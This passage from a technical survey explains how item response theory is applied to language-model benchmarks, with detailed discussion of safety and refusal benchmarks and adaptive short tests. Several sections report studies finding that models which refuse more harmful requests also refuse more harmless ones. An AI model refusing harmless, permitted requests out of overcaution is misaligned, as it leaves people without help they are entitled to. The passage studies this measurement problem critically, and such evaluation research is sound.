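Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, show the same shift on a real benchmark. They calculated the information of every item in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, for a simulated model whose ability rises steadily during training. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. Their method therefore picks each new item to suit the model's current estimated ability, as some computerised exams do for students.

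The formula gives a lower limit on the error. It assumes that a and b are known exactly, but they are estimates. It also treats each item as independent evidence. If a benchmark contains ten paraphrases of one request and models always respond to them the same way, the formula counts the same evidence ten times and makes the standard error about three times too small.

### Three measures of remaining signal

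There is no standard measure of the share of a benchmark that still carries signal. Three measures are easy to compute, but they can disagree widely. For example, an invented refusal benchmark has 60 sharp, easy items, 30 blunt ones and 10 sharp, hard ones, all with the parameters in the table above. Leading models at θ = 2 score about 86% on it. The benchmark's information is 15.7 for these models and 62.6 for models at θ = 0, so the standard error of the leading models' ability estimates is 0.25, twice that for models at θ = 0.

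| Measure | Result for leading models at θ = 2 |
|---|---|
| Share of items with any variance among the five strongest models | about 38% |
| Smallest share of items that supplies 90% of the test information at their ability | 69% |
| Present test information as a share of its peak | 25% |

The share of items with any variance among the strongest models can be calculated from their rows alone, without fitting an item response model. But if all five models had exactly the same ability, the 38% here would be expected by chance alone. With twenty such models, the share would rise to about 58%. The measure also counts items with wrong labels if the models disagree on them.

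Requiring a minimum variance can help if the threshold is high enough. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) discarded items whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. Their cohorts had 29 to 82 models, and in any cohort of fewer than 99, one model whose result differs from the rest keeps an item above that threshold.

For the 90% measure, the tester ranks the items by their information at the leading models' ability and counts from the top until the items supply 90% of the total. If those models differ in ability, each item's information can be summed over them. The measure reflects how evenly the information is spread across items, not how much there is. In the example, deleting the ten hard items would remove 64% of the information about leading models, yet the measure would rise from 69% to 88%. The measure is also sensitive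 to errors in the discrimination a, which is squared in the information formula. If the fit doubles an item's true discrimination, it quadruples the item's apparent information at its own difficulty, so a few items overestimated by chance can seem to supply nearly all of the test's information.

Information as a share of its peak is the best of the three measures for tracking a benchmark's decline, because it falls as the leading models move away from the items. Deleting the ten hard items would lower it from 25% to 9%, as it should. However, the share is relative to the benchmark's own peak, so a benchmark with the same mix and ten times as many items would also score 25%, even though its standard error would be 0.08 instead of 0.25. Adding 60 more easy items would lower the share to 16% while making the test slightly more precise. A new benchmark that is too hard for today's models also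 has a low share, because its information peaks at a higher ability than theirs. Reports of this share should therefore include the standard error at the leading models' ability.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses another measure, the slope of an item's curve at the best model's ability, and treats a high slope as a sign of headroom. At θ = 2, the three items in the first table have slopes of 0.04 (the sharp, easy item), 0.10 (the blunt one) and 0.50 (the hard one). A low slope is harder to interpret, since the item may be too easy, too blunt or far too hard.

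The tester calculates all the measures that use θ at the estimated abilities of particular models, and a saturated benchmark estimates those abilities least precisely. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation at abilities one standard error higher and lower.

### Fitting the model

The tester observes only passes and fails, so the fit has to estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together. A simple procedure alternates between models and items:

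1. Remove responses that the judge could not score, and set aside items that every model passed or failed, because no finite difficulty fits them.
2. Give each model a rough starting ability, based on its headline score.
3. Holding the abilities fixed, find the a and b for each item that make its passes and fails most probable.
4. Holding the items fixed, find the most probable θ for each model, then reset the scale to its chosen zero and unit.
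5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Items set aside in the first step still belong in the denominator when we calculate what share of the benchmark carries signal. Leaving them out would overstate how much of an old benchmark is still informative.

Takayama and Shimizu use an alternating procedure of this kind and warn that it may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Running it from several starting points is an easy precaution. Marginal maximum likelihood, the more common method, fits the items by averaging over a distribution of abilities, usually a normal one, instead of fixing one value for each ability. It then estimates each model's ability afterwards. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* to fit eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models.

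Hofmann and colleagues instead used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters and so directly shows how uncertain each parameter is. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes useful checks for this method. Several independent chains of draws should agree, and the number of effectively independent draws should be large. The paper also checks the response matrix before fitting by ranking the models and items by success rate and measuring how well the results follow that order. If a tester has run each item several times, the fit can use the number of passes instead of a single pass or fail.

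Standard software can fail on large benchmarks. Qu and colleagues ran mirt, a widely used R package, on six general benchmarks with results from 2,211 models. It worked on the two smallest, with 541 and 756 items, but did not converge on the other four, with 1,192 to 12,032 items. Near-constant items and pairs of items with almost identical results are typical causes of non-convergence, and old safety benchmarks have plenty of both. In simulations, the Python package py-irt recovered the true parameters much less accurately than the alternatives. Qu and colleagues were testing their own faster method, so they had an interest in finding such faults. However, a tester can easily check for them by simulating data with known parameters and seeing whether the software recovers them.

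### One, two, three or four parameters

The two-parameter model belongs to a family whose largest common member has four:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Here c is a floor, the chance that a very weak model passes, and d is a ceiling, the chance that a very strong one does. The three-parameter model sets d to 1, and the two-parameter model also sets c to 0. The one-parameter model, often called the Rasch model, keeps both settings and gives every item the same discrimination.

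A floor makes sense for multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, where a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Guessing makes items less informative: with c = 0.25, the sharp items in the first table would supply 0.60 at their own difficulty instead of 1.00. On a refusal test, a judge that passes some harmful responses could create a floor, and one that fails some safe responses could create a ceiling below 1.

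Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all four models on each of their eight benchmarks. On every benchmark, they used a statistical test to reject the hypothesis that all items discriminate equally. Adding a floor improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters only on HarmBench, and adding a ceiling never did. They therefore chose the two-parameter model.

The evidence for using two parameters rather than one is mixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the two versions using AIC and BIC, which both reward fit and penalise extra parameters. The two-parameter version scored better on AIC for all eight benchmarks, but the one-parameter version scored better on BIC, which has the heavier penalty, for seven. They attribute the BIC result to the size of that penalty and point out that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. That variation is a good reason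 to believe that discriminations differ, but it does not guarantee that around 170 models are enough to estimate each one well.

The choice of item response model affects which items seem worth keeping. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models with one, two and three parameters to the responses of about 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks. For school mathematics problems, they compared the most informative half of the items under the one-parameter model with the most informative half under the two-parameter model. The two halves typically shared about 57% of their items, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

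They also checked how well each selected half reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of models left out of the fit. On the other benchmark, a multilingual version of MMLU, the median rank correlation was 1.00 for items chosen with the one-parameter model, 0.83 with two parameters and 0.69 with three. Estimates of discrimination also agreed much less across languages than estimates of difficulty. An item response model that leaves out a real property of the items can therefore select better than one that estimates the property badly. For most safety benchmarks, it seems sensible to fit the two-parameter model, refit with one parameter, and be wary of any item that looks valuable only because of an extreme discrimination estimate.

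Zhou and colleagues took the opposite approach with PSN-IRT, in which one small neural network estimates each model's ability and another estimates each item's four parameters. They trained it on 12 models' results on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. It predicted 80% of held-out results correctly, compared with at most 72% for four-parameter models fitted by older methods. But a neural version of the one-parameter model did almost exactly as well, so the extra parameters probably contributed little to the gain.

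The item estimates call for more caution than the predictions because each item has four parameters and only 12 results. Zhou and colleagues report that the parameters barely depend on which other items are in the training data, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 between fits on random subsets and fits on all the items. But all these fits used the same 12 models, so any chance pattern in their answers would affect every fit, and a test of the item estimates' stability has to change the models too.

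PSN-IRT also estimated the hardest items to be far below the level of the best models, with difficulties that rarely exceeded 1.0 against abilities above 3.0. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy for those models. Some items can be interpreted differently, because the four-parameter model can fit repeated failures by strong models with either a high difficulty or a low ceiling, and 12 results are hardly enough to distinguish the two.

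### Few models and many items

School exams may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, whereas benchmarks have many items but few models. Adding items does not make up for the shortage of models. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, adding items made ability estimates more accurate but hardly improved item estimates, while adding models did the reverse.

Suppose 80 models answer 400 items. There are 32,000 results for estimating 880 parameters, but only 80 results for each item. If 76 of the models pass an item, only four failures are available to estimate both where its curve lies and how steep it is.

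Hard items have a similar problem. The information that a model's result gives about an item's difficulty is also a²P(1 − P), so models with abilities close to that difficulty give the most information. If only the best model passes an item, few models are close to it, and its parameter estimates are very uncertain. The items that matter most for comparing leading models therefore often have the least reliable estimates.

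If the ten strongest models in a cohort pass an item and all the others fail, a steeper curve always fits better, so the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Perfect splits like this can easily arise by chance in a small cohort. A tester who ranks the items by discrimination will then put these chance splits at the top of the list.

Running the same model again does not solve this. Takayama and Shimizu explain that repeated runs reduce the noise in one model's results but do not add independent models. Closely related models also add less information than the usual standard errors imply, because those errors are calculated as if the models were independent. It does help to use the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer on a multiple-choice test, when that probability is available. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved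 the item estimates more than adding the same number of models with only pass/fail results. However, many providers do not release these probabilities, and for models that reason before they answer, there is no single probability to use.

The usual remedy is a prior, which specifies which parameter values are plausible before the data come in. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use one prior that makes very large discrimination values improbable and another that discourages extreme difficulties. An item's estimates then stay near typical values unless there is enough data to move them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses priors for the same reason in a benchmark of mathematical proofs.

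Priors also affect the ability estimates of models that pass every item. The best-fitting ability for such a model is infinite. A prior makes the estimate finite, but its value then depends partly on the prior. A gap between two such models is not very reliable if it changes a lot under another reasonable prior.

### The split-half test

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether discrimination estimates hold for a different set of models. They randomly split the cohort in half and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over 10 random splits.

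| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the top items' apparent advantage came from which models happened to be in one half. Information falls faster than discrimination because it depends on the square of discrimination. An item that keeps 28% of its discrimination keeps only about 8% of its information at its own difficulty, while one that keeps 76% keeps about 58%.

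The test takes little effort, and anyone who ranks items by information should run it. But a prior strong enough to force all discriminations to be equal would score 100%, and the ranking would be meaningless. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which is evidence against this problem in their fit. A tester can also check that the priors improve predictions for models left out of the fit.

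Estimates from the full cohort should be more stable than these figures suggest, because each half contains only half the models. But the test can also overstate stability. Random halves share model families, so a quirk common to one family can appear in both halves and look like a real property of the item. Keeping each family entirely in one half would make the test stricter.

### What the large simulation study found

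A split-half test cannot show whether the estimates are correct, because nobody knows the true parameters of a real item, but a simulation can, because its parameters are known. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (July 2026). They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three IRT models, and tried to recover the parameters with four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, a faster approximation called variational inference, and a neural estimator of the same type as PSN-IRT.

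The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones still ran, but they could give unreliable results for items and model rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Because they return a full table of parameters even then, this problem can be harder to notice than an estimator's failure to run.

Testers should consider the spread of the models' abilities as well as the number of models, and run diagnostics before relying on the fit. A cohort of 100 models made up of a cluster of old ones and a cluster of new ones has few models of intermediate ability, so it provides little information about items of intermediate difficulty. A safety tester who adds weak models to find faulty items can easily create such a gap.

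A tester can estimate how many models a benchmark needs by running a similar simulation. The tester treats the fitted parameters as true, simulates a new response matrix with the same number of models, and fits the parameters again. If half of the 25 most informative items drop out of the top 25, the cohort is too small to support decisions about individual items. It may still be large enough to estimate the information of the whole test, because errors in individual items partly cancel out. Repeating the simulation with 50 or 100 more models shows whether collecting them would be worthwhile.

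### Items measured on weaker models

Even a large cohort of models may not represent later ones. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They set aside the 14 best of 70 models and calculated how strongly success on each item correlated with overall performance, first among the weaker models and then among the best. Items with a high correlation in the weaker group often did not have one in the stronger group. Some items were too hard for every weak model but separated the strong ones well, while others separated the weak models but were too easy for all the strong ones. The correlations agreed better when the researchers split the models at random, so the gap in strength was the likely cause.

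They concluded that methods from human testing offered little help with language models. They also tried a method that uses IRT to choose 100 items from each benchmark. It estimated average scores fairly well, but in the worst case it reversed the order of 12% of model pairs, and reversals were more common among the better models.

The information formula predicts the first result, since an item's usefulness depends on the ability of the models that take it. Difficulty and discrimination are supposed to stay fixed when the models change, which is the main reason to prefer them to correlations. But we can estimate them only if the cohort includes models near the item's difficulty. If the cohort is weak and every model fails an item, neither method can estimate how well that item separates models.

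Some of the trouble with short tests comes from giving every model the same items. Hofmann and colleagues found that choosing items to suit each model's ability made scores much steadier from one stage of training to the next than several fixed selections did. But they studied models in training, so their result does not show that old item parameters will hold for new leading models. Testers need to refit the parameters as those models arrive, and any forecast of an item's usefulness beyond the current best model is an extrapolation.

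### What a single scale assumes

Every formula so far gives each model one ability, θ. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that this implies a model with a higher θ is more likely to pass every item. Using one ability also implies that, once it is known, a model's result on one item gives no further clue to its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* adds that this second condition can fail even though language models do not remember earlier items, because the condition depends on what the items have in common.

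Safety benchmarks can easily break both conditions. A strict model may refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, so a benchmark that contains both has no single direction that counts as better. A single-scale fit would also assign low discrimination to items 5 and 6 of the invented matrix, even if each measures a different kind of refusal very well.

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a separate slope for each of them. With two dimensions, the formula becomes

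P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where d now stands for how easy the item is. An item about phishing might depend mostly on θ₁ and one about weapons mostly on θ₂. Information then depends on direction, so a benchmark can be saturated on one ability and still carry signal on the other. This form also lets a high value of one ability make up for a low value of the other, which will not suit every kind of item.

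Adding dimensions always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so the tester needs held-out data to choose how many to include. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the items of all eight benchmarks together for 134 models, each time leaving out a fifth of the models and checking how well the fit predicted their responses. A second dimension improved the predictions a great deal, a third added about half that gain, and a fourth helped only slightly. Two dimensions gave the best BIC. They are confident that there are at least two abilities and consider a third plausible.

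Each added dimension requires another slope for every item. With four dimensions, the fit had about 25,000 item parameters for those 134 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore used a simpler method for their main analysis, fitting a single scale to each benchmark and then looking for patterns in the correlations between the resulting abilities. This method is more stable, but it cannot reveal different abilities within one benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues also tried multidimensional models on general benchmarks and got worse results than with one scale per benchmark, so extra dimensions are worth adding only where they improve predictions.

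Luo and colleagues use a latent-space model that starts from a one-parameter item response model and places each tested model and each item as a point on a two-dimensional map. The further a tested model is from an item, the less likely it is to pass that item, after accounting for the model's overall ability and the item's difficulty. The tester can look for groups of items on the map and then read them, without deciding in advance what the dimensions mean.

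Luo and colleagues fitted such a map to 1,348 models and the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. In one task about following directions, the items formed two clusters by correct answer, with 145 "No" items in one and 105 "Yes" items in the other. Some models evidently did better on one answer than on the other, whether because of the items' content or how the test scored the answers. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but removing the estimated effect of the answer categories from their scores moved them hundreds of places in the rankings, in opposite directions.

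On a refusal benchmark, a map like this might separate items by type of harm, style of prompt or a quirk of the judge, and the tester would have to read the items to find out which. Fitting the map means estimating two coordinates for every item as well as its difficulty, and few safety benchmarks have results from anywhere near 1,348 models. With a cohort of 80, a cluster on the map is a reason to look at the items, much like a low item–rest correlation, and the tester should check that the cluster reappears when the map is fitted to different models.

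## What item-level studies of safety benchmarks have found

Two studies from 2026 fitted IRT models to widely used safety benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues wanted to make testing cheaper, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also asked what the benchmarks measure. Both found that a small part of a safety benchmark can often reproduce its ranking of models. This does not show that the remaining items carry no signal.

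### How unevenly the items discriminate

Spagliardi and colleagues took four response matrices from HELM Safety and ran 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks for about $100. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark and summarised the discriminations by their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0 when all items discriminate equally.

| Benchmark | What counts as a pass | Models | Items | Coefficient of variation |
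|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Safe response to a plainly harmful request | 77 | 100 | 0.46 |
| HarmBench | Safe response to a harmful request | 77 | 400 | 0.61 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Safe response to a person trying to provoke harm | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Safe response in one of 314 risk categories | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Choice of the safe answer | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 |
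| WMDP (biology) | No correct answer to a question about dangerous biology | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 |

In the last three benchmarks, most items discriminate weakly and a few very sharply. A tester who knew which items were sharp could skip many of the others. The items in SimpleSafetyTests are more alike, so a tester would gain less by choosing among them.

The two highest coefficients are also the least certain, because they come from only 29 results per item. Noise widens the spread of the estimates and the prior narrows it, so the coefficient does not show how much the items really differ. Spagliardi and colleagues also used py-irt, which did poorly in Qu and colleagues' simulations. They used variational inference, one of the scalable methods that Jiang and colleagues warn about for small cohorts. The fitted model reproduced the items' pass rates closely, with a typical error of at most 0.04,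 but this comparison used the same models that supplied the data.

### What ability estimates add near the ceiling

On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models score above 95%, yet their estimated abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT can still distinguish models whose scores have saturated. They cite two models that score 95.7% and 99.9% but differ by nearly five units of estimated ability.

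These two models were easy to tell apart. On 1,000 prompts, their scores correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure, a difference more than six times its standard error.

Much of the five-unit gap comes from the change of scale. The log-odds of a score s, ln(s / (1 − s)), are 3.1 for 95.7% and 6.9 for 99.9%, so the models are 3.8 units apart before any information about individual items is used. If every item had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 0.78, the gap under IRT would be 4.9 units.

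The change of scale stretches the errors too. The table assumes 1,000 identical items with a discrimination of 1 and leaves out the prior.

| Failures in 1,000 | Score | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 95.7% | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 4.6 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.00 |

On the ability scale, a model with one failure is 1.1 units above a model with three. The two look well separated, but the gap comes from a difference of only two failures, and its standard error is about 1.2.

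The prior also affects the highest ability estimates. Spagliardi and colleagues used a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, under which an ability of 6.06 is extremely improbable. According to their formula, the estimate is the ability at which the expected failures, weighted by discrimination, exceed the observed ones by 6.06. If the discriminations are near 1, the prior lowers the estimate so much that it implies about seven failures for a model that had one.

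Item response theory (IRT) also weights each item. In the two-parameter model, a model's results affect its ability estimate only through the summed discriminations of the items it passes, where discrimination is how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Two models that each fail ten items will therefore get different ability estimates if one fails high-discrimination items and the other fails low-discrimination ones. This can be an improvement, since low-discrimination items are often mislabelled. Hofmann and colleagues tested the idea on models in training by using results on one benchmark to predict each model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With 100 random items, the predictions were wrong by 16.9 places on average when they used the share of items passed, and by 10.6 when they used IRT ability.

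On the six safety benchmarks, the weights hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation between ability and score of at least 0.97 on each. When Spagliardi and colleagues drew random subsets of items, ranking the models by ability usually matched the full benchmark about as well as ranking them by score. However, they treated the full benchmark's plain score as correct, so any improvement on it would have counted as an error. They did not try to predict results on other benchmarks, because they think the harms that safety benchmarks cover are too different for such a test to make sense. It therefore remains open whether the weights make safety scores more accurate.

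### Three abilities and the problem of over-caution

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected their own model responses to 5,255 items from eight benchmarks, one per model and item. They dropped items that went unanswered or gave the same result for every model, which left 5,067. So nearly every item still separates some of the models, which range from one billion to about a trillion parameters, but this doesn't show how many items separate the leading models.

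To find patterns in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, they used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. (These figures describe differences in the eight abilities, not in the individual passes and fails.)

| Factor | Benchmarks | Main correlations between abilities |
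|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark; OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | HarmBench with SORRY-Bench 0.89; each with OR-Bench-Hard between −0.67 and −0.77 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | About 0.5 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

The factor names are interpretations. Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests, yet it falls under the same factor as TruthfulQA and not with the other refusal tests, so a benchmark's stated purpose is not a reliable guide to what it measures. The third factor has the weakest support. It depends on two benchmarks, the only two in the study scored by string matching, which searches the response for set phrases. Some of what they share may therefore come from the scoring method and not from the models' behaviour.

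The OR-Bench-Hard result matters most for choosing items. The benchmark contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. The negative correlations mean that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, as *SSP-Bench* also found. A HarmBench item can therefore have high discrimination because it separates cautious models from permissive ones, even if the cautious models are no better at recognising harm.

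IRT cannot show whether items mostly measure caution when the fit includes only harmful prompts. A tester can check this by comparing models that refuse about the same share of harmless prompts. If a group of items no longer separates those models, the items were mostly measuring caution. The check works better for groups of items than for single items because few models will have similar enough refusal rates.

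Over-caution also distorts averages across benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight benchmarks as published, 25 random items reproduced the resulting ranking with a correlation of only 0.65. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the correlation to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing items achieved. The reversed average measures strictness more coherently, but it is a worse measure of safety because it gives models credit for refusing harmless requests. It is therefore better to publish a separate score for each ability.

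### Harmful and harmless prompts in one benchmark

The same mixture can occur inside a single benchmark, as the Allen Institute for AI found with a multidimensional IRT model. The institute's *BenchMIRT* (2026) covers the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. The fit used no information about which benchmarks were which, but its two main dimensions matched general reasoning and safety.

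WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards, and 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. Results on the harmful prompts correlate with the safety dimension, while results on the harmless ones correlate more closely with general reasoning. Because the harmless prompts make up only 11% of the items, the overall score still tracks safety closely, and a large change in over-refusal would barely affect it.

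This differs from the result for OR-Bench-Hard, where answering harmless prompts was the opposite of strictness. One likely reason is that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning tests, so a reasoning dimension was unlikely to appear. Ai2 notes that the dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks. A model may also refuse a harmless prompt out of general caution, because it fails to recognize that the prompt is harmless, or both. In either case, results on harmful and harmless prompts belong in separate scores.

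Scores on some benchmarks classed as safety tests mainly reflect reasoning ability. Scores on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, have a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. WMDP scores correlate at −0.89 with reasoning, because a model passes by not giving the correct answer. The sharp WMDP items that Spagliardi and colleagues found therefore probably separate models that know less biology from models that know more. These items are useful for tracking dangerous knowledge, but passing them is not evidence that a model is better behaved.

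BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the results withheld from it, compared with 70% for a guess based on each model's average score. The average score was slightly better, however, for ranking models on the withheld questions. BenchMIRT is mainly useful for showing which kinds of items behave differently. The models it covers all date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer models may show different results.

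### Fixed short tests and adaptive tests

Estimates of item parameters also make it possible to run fewer items. A fixed short test gives every model the same small selection. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, developed an influential version:

1. Collect the results of earlier models on the full benchmark and fit an IRT model with several abilities.
2. Group the items into as many clusters as the short test will have items, so that each cluster contains items with similar parameters.
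3. Keep the item closest to the centre of each cluster and give it a weight equal to the cluster's share of the benchmark.
4. Run the new model on these items and take the weighted average as an estimate of its full score.

A refinement uses the fitted model to predict the new model's results on the other items, then combines this prediction with the weighted average. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, the estimates were on average within about 2 points of the full score.

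This method is meant to select a representative set of items, so easy items keep their full weight. Spagliardi and colleagues tested alternatives that select informative items instead. The simplest adds up each item's information over all the calibration models and keeps the items with the highest totals. A better one adds one item at a time, choosing the item that most reduces the summed standard errors of the models' ability estimates. This avoids choosing many items that are informative about the same models. With 51 items from Anthropic Red Team, rankings from the one-at-a-time method had an average correlation of 0.87 with the full ranking, compared with 0.68 for the simplest method.

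An adaptive test chooses different items for each model. In Fluid Benchmarking, the method that Hofmann and colleagues developed and Spagliardi and colleagues applied to safety, the steps are:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current estimate.
3. Run the model on the item with the most information and mark the response.
4. Update the ability estimate, keeping the item parameters fixed.
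5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the test reaches a set number of items or the standard error is small enough.

Models that take different items can still be compared by their IRT abilities, which are on one scale, but not by the share of items they pass. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing at a fixed standard error on HellaSwag, the number of items needed ranged from about 20 to more than 80 over one training run. Adaptive selection also avoids most faulty items, because they tend to have low discrimination. Random 100-item selections from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selections.

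### How few items reproduce a safety ranking

Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated the items on all but ten of the models, then measured how closely a subset's ranking of those ten matched the full benchmark's. They repeated this over 70 to 100 random splits. The table gives the number of items at which the adaptive test first reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random items.

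| Benchmark | Items used | Saving | Adaptive test | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 99.9% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 96% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 80% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 94% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | not reached | 0.82 | 0.97 |

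On HarmBench, choosing items was no better than sampling them at random. On SafetyBench it was worse: random items reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it with more than 3,000. Ability estimates from random items also reached 0.97, so the scoring did not cause the problem. The selections were probably too narrow, since forcing a step-by-step selection to cover all levels of difficulty raised its correlation from 0.82 to 0.91. Only 19 models were used to calibrate 11,435 items, so many of the items that seemed to separate models best may also have done so by chance.

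Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models and mainly measured the error in the estimated full score. About ten adaptive items estimated HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. This was 97% to 99% fewer items than in the full benchmarks. At 25 items, the advantage fell to 4–21%. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. The truthfulness test ranked models much better than random items did (0.83 against 0.67), but the contextual harm test did about as well as random items (0.89 against 0.87).

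The HarmBench result may be more favourable for several reasons, including the larger cohort, the use of a version with 296 items instead of 400, and the different measure of success. In both studies, though, careful selection helps most when a tester can run very few items. A tester who can run a few hundred gains little from it.

Work on general benchmarks has reached similar results. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from 2% to 50% of the items, using 70 benchmarks. On text benchmarks, random subsets missed the full score by 3.5 points on average and tinyBenchmarks missed it by 3.7. The comparison put tinyBenchmarks at a disadvantage, because each method had only five models to learn from and methods of that kind improve with more. Random selection occasionally produces a subset that is too easy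 or too hard for nearly all models. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing 128 random subsets and keeping the one on which five trial models score closest to their average on a larger pool of items.

A rank correlation of 0.90 can also hide many errors in the order of closely ranked models. If a short test ranked ten models correctly except that it swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore measures how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark before a short test ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten items, no method reached that rate for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of pairs were too close for a 25-item test to rank reliably. Separating models about two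 points apart often took 250 items, and at that length choosing items at random was competitive with the other selection methods.

Leading models often score closer together than that on an old refusal benchmark. A short test can be good enough to detect that a training run has damaged a model's safeguards but useless for deciding which of two leading models is safer.

### Redundant items and uninformative items

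An item is uninformative about a group of models if its result would barely narrow the estimates of their abilities, for example because they all pass it. An informative item is redundant if other items already provide the same information. For example, if five requests for phishing emails all separate strict models from lax ones in the same way, one of them can replace the other four.

The savings of 80% to 99.9% do not show how many items are uninformative. If only a few dozen of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items carried signal, a random selection of 38 would usually contain none of them and would rank the models badly. But 38 random items reached a correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, compared with 0.94 for the adaptive test. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that larger random subsets catch up with the adaptive test because they start to include, by chance, the items that best distinguish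 models. That may be part of the reason, but for random subsets to work this well, the signal must be spread over many items that largely repeat one another.

Redundant items add to the work of running a benchmark, and the tester can reduce that work by running fewer items. But if the benchmark also serves as a checklist, dropping items leaves some risks unchecked. Six items can cover at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories. A tester who runs only six may rank the models correctly and still not find out that one model readily helps with a particular kind of fraud.

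Uninformative items are a different problem that selection cannot solve. No item has negative information, so a subset cannot carry more information than the full benchmark. At best, it loses very little. If two leading models pass 98% and 99% of a benchmark's items, a random 25-item test will give both a perfect score almost half the time. An adaptive test would do better by choosing the hardest items, but it could not separate the models more precisely than IRT scoring on the whole benchmark.

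Adaptive testing can recover signal from a benchmark only if some of its items are still difficult enough for the model. Hofmann and colleagues found that over the last 30% of a model's training, its share of passes on 500 random HellaSwag items showed no clear upward trend, while its ability estimated from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. HellaSwag still had items difficult enough for that model, but easy items had diluted their signal in the plain average. Adaptive testing would have no signal to recover from a refusal benchmark whose hardest prompts are no longer difficult for the leading models.

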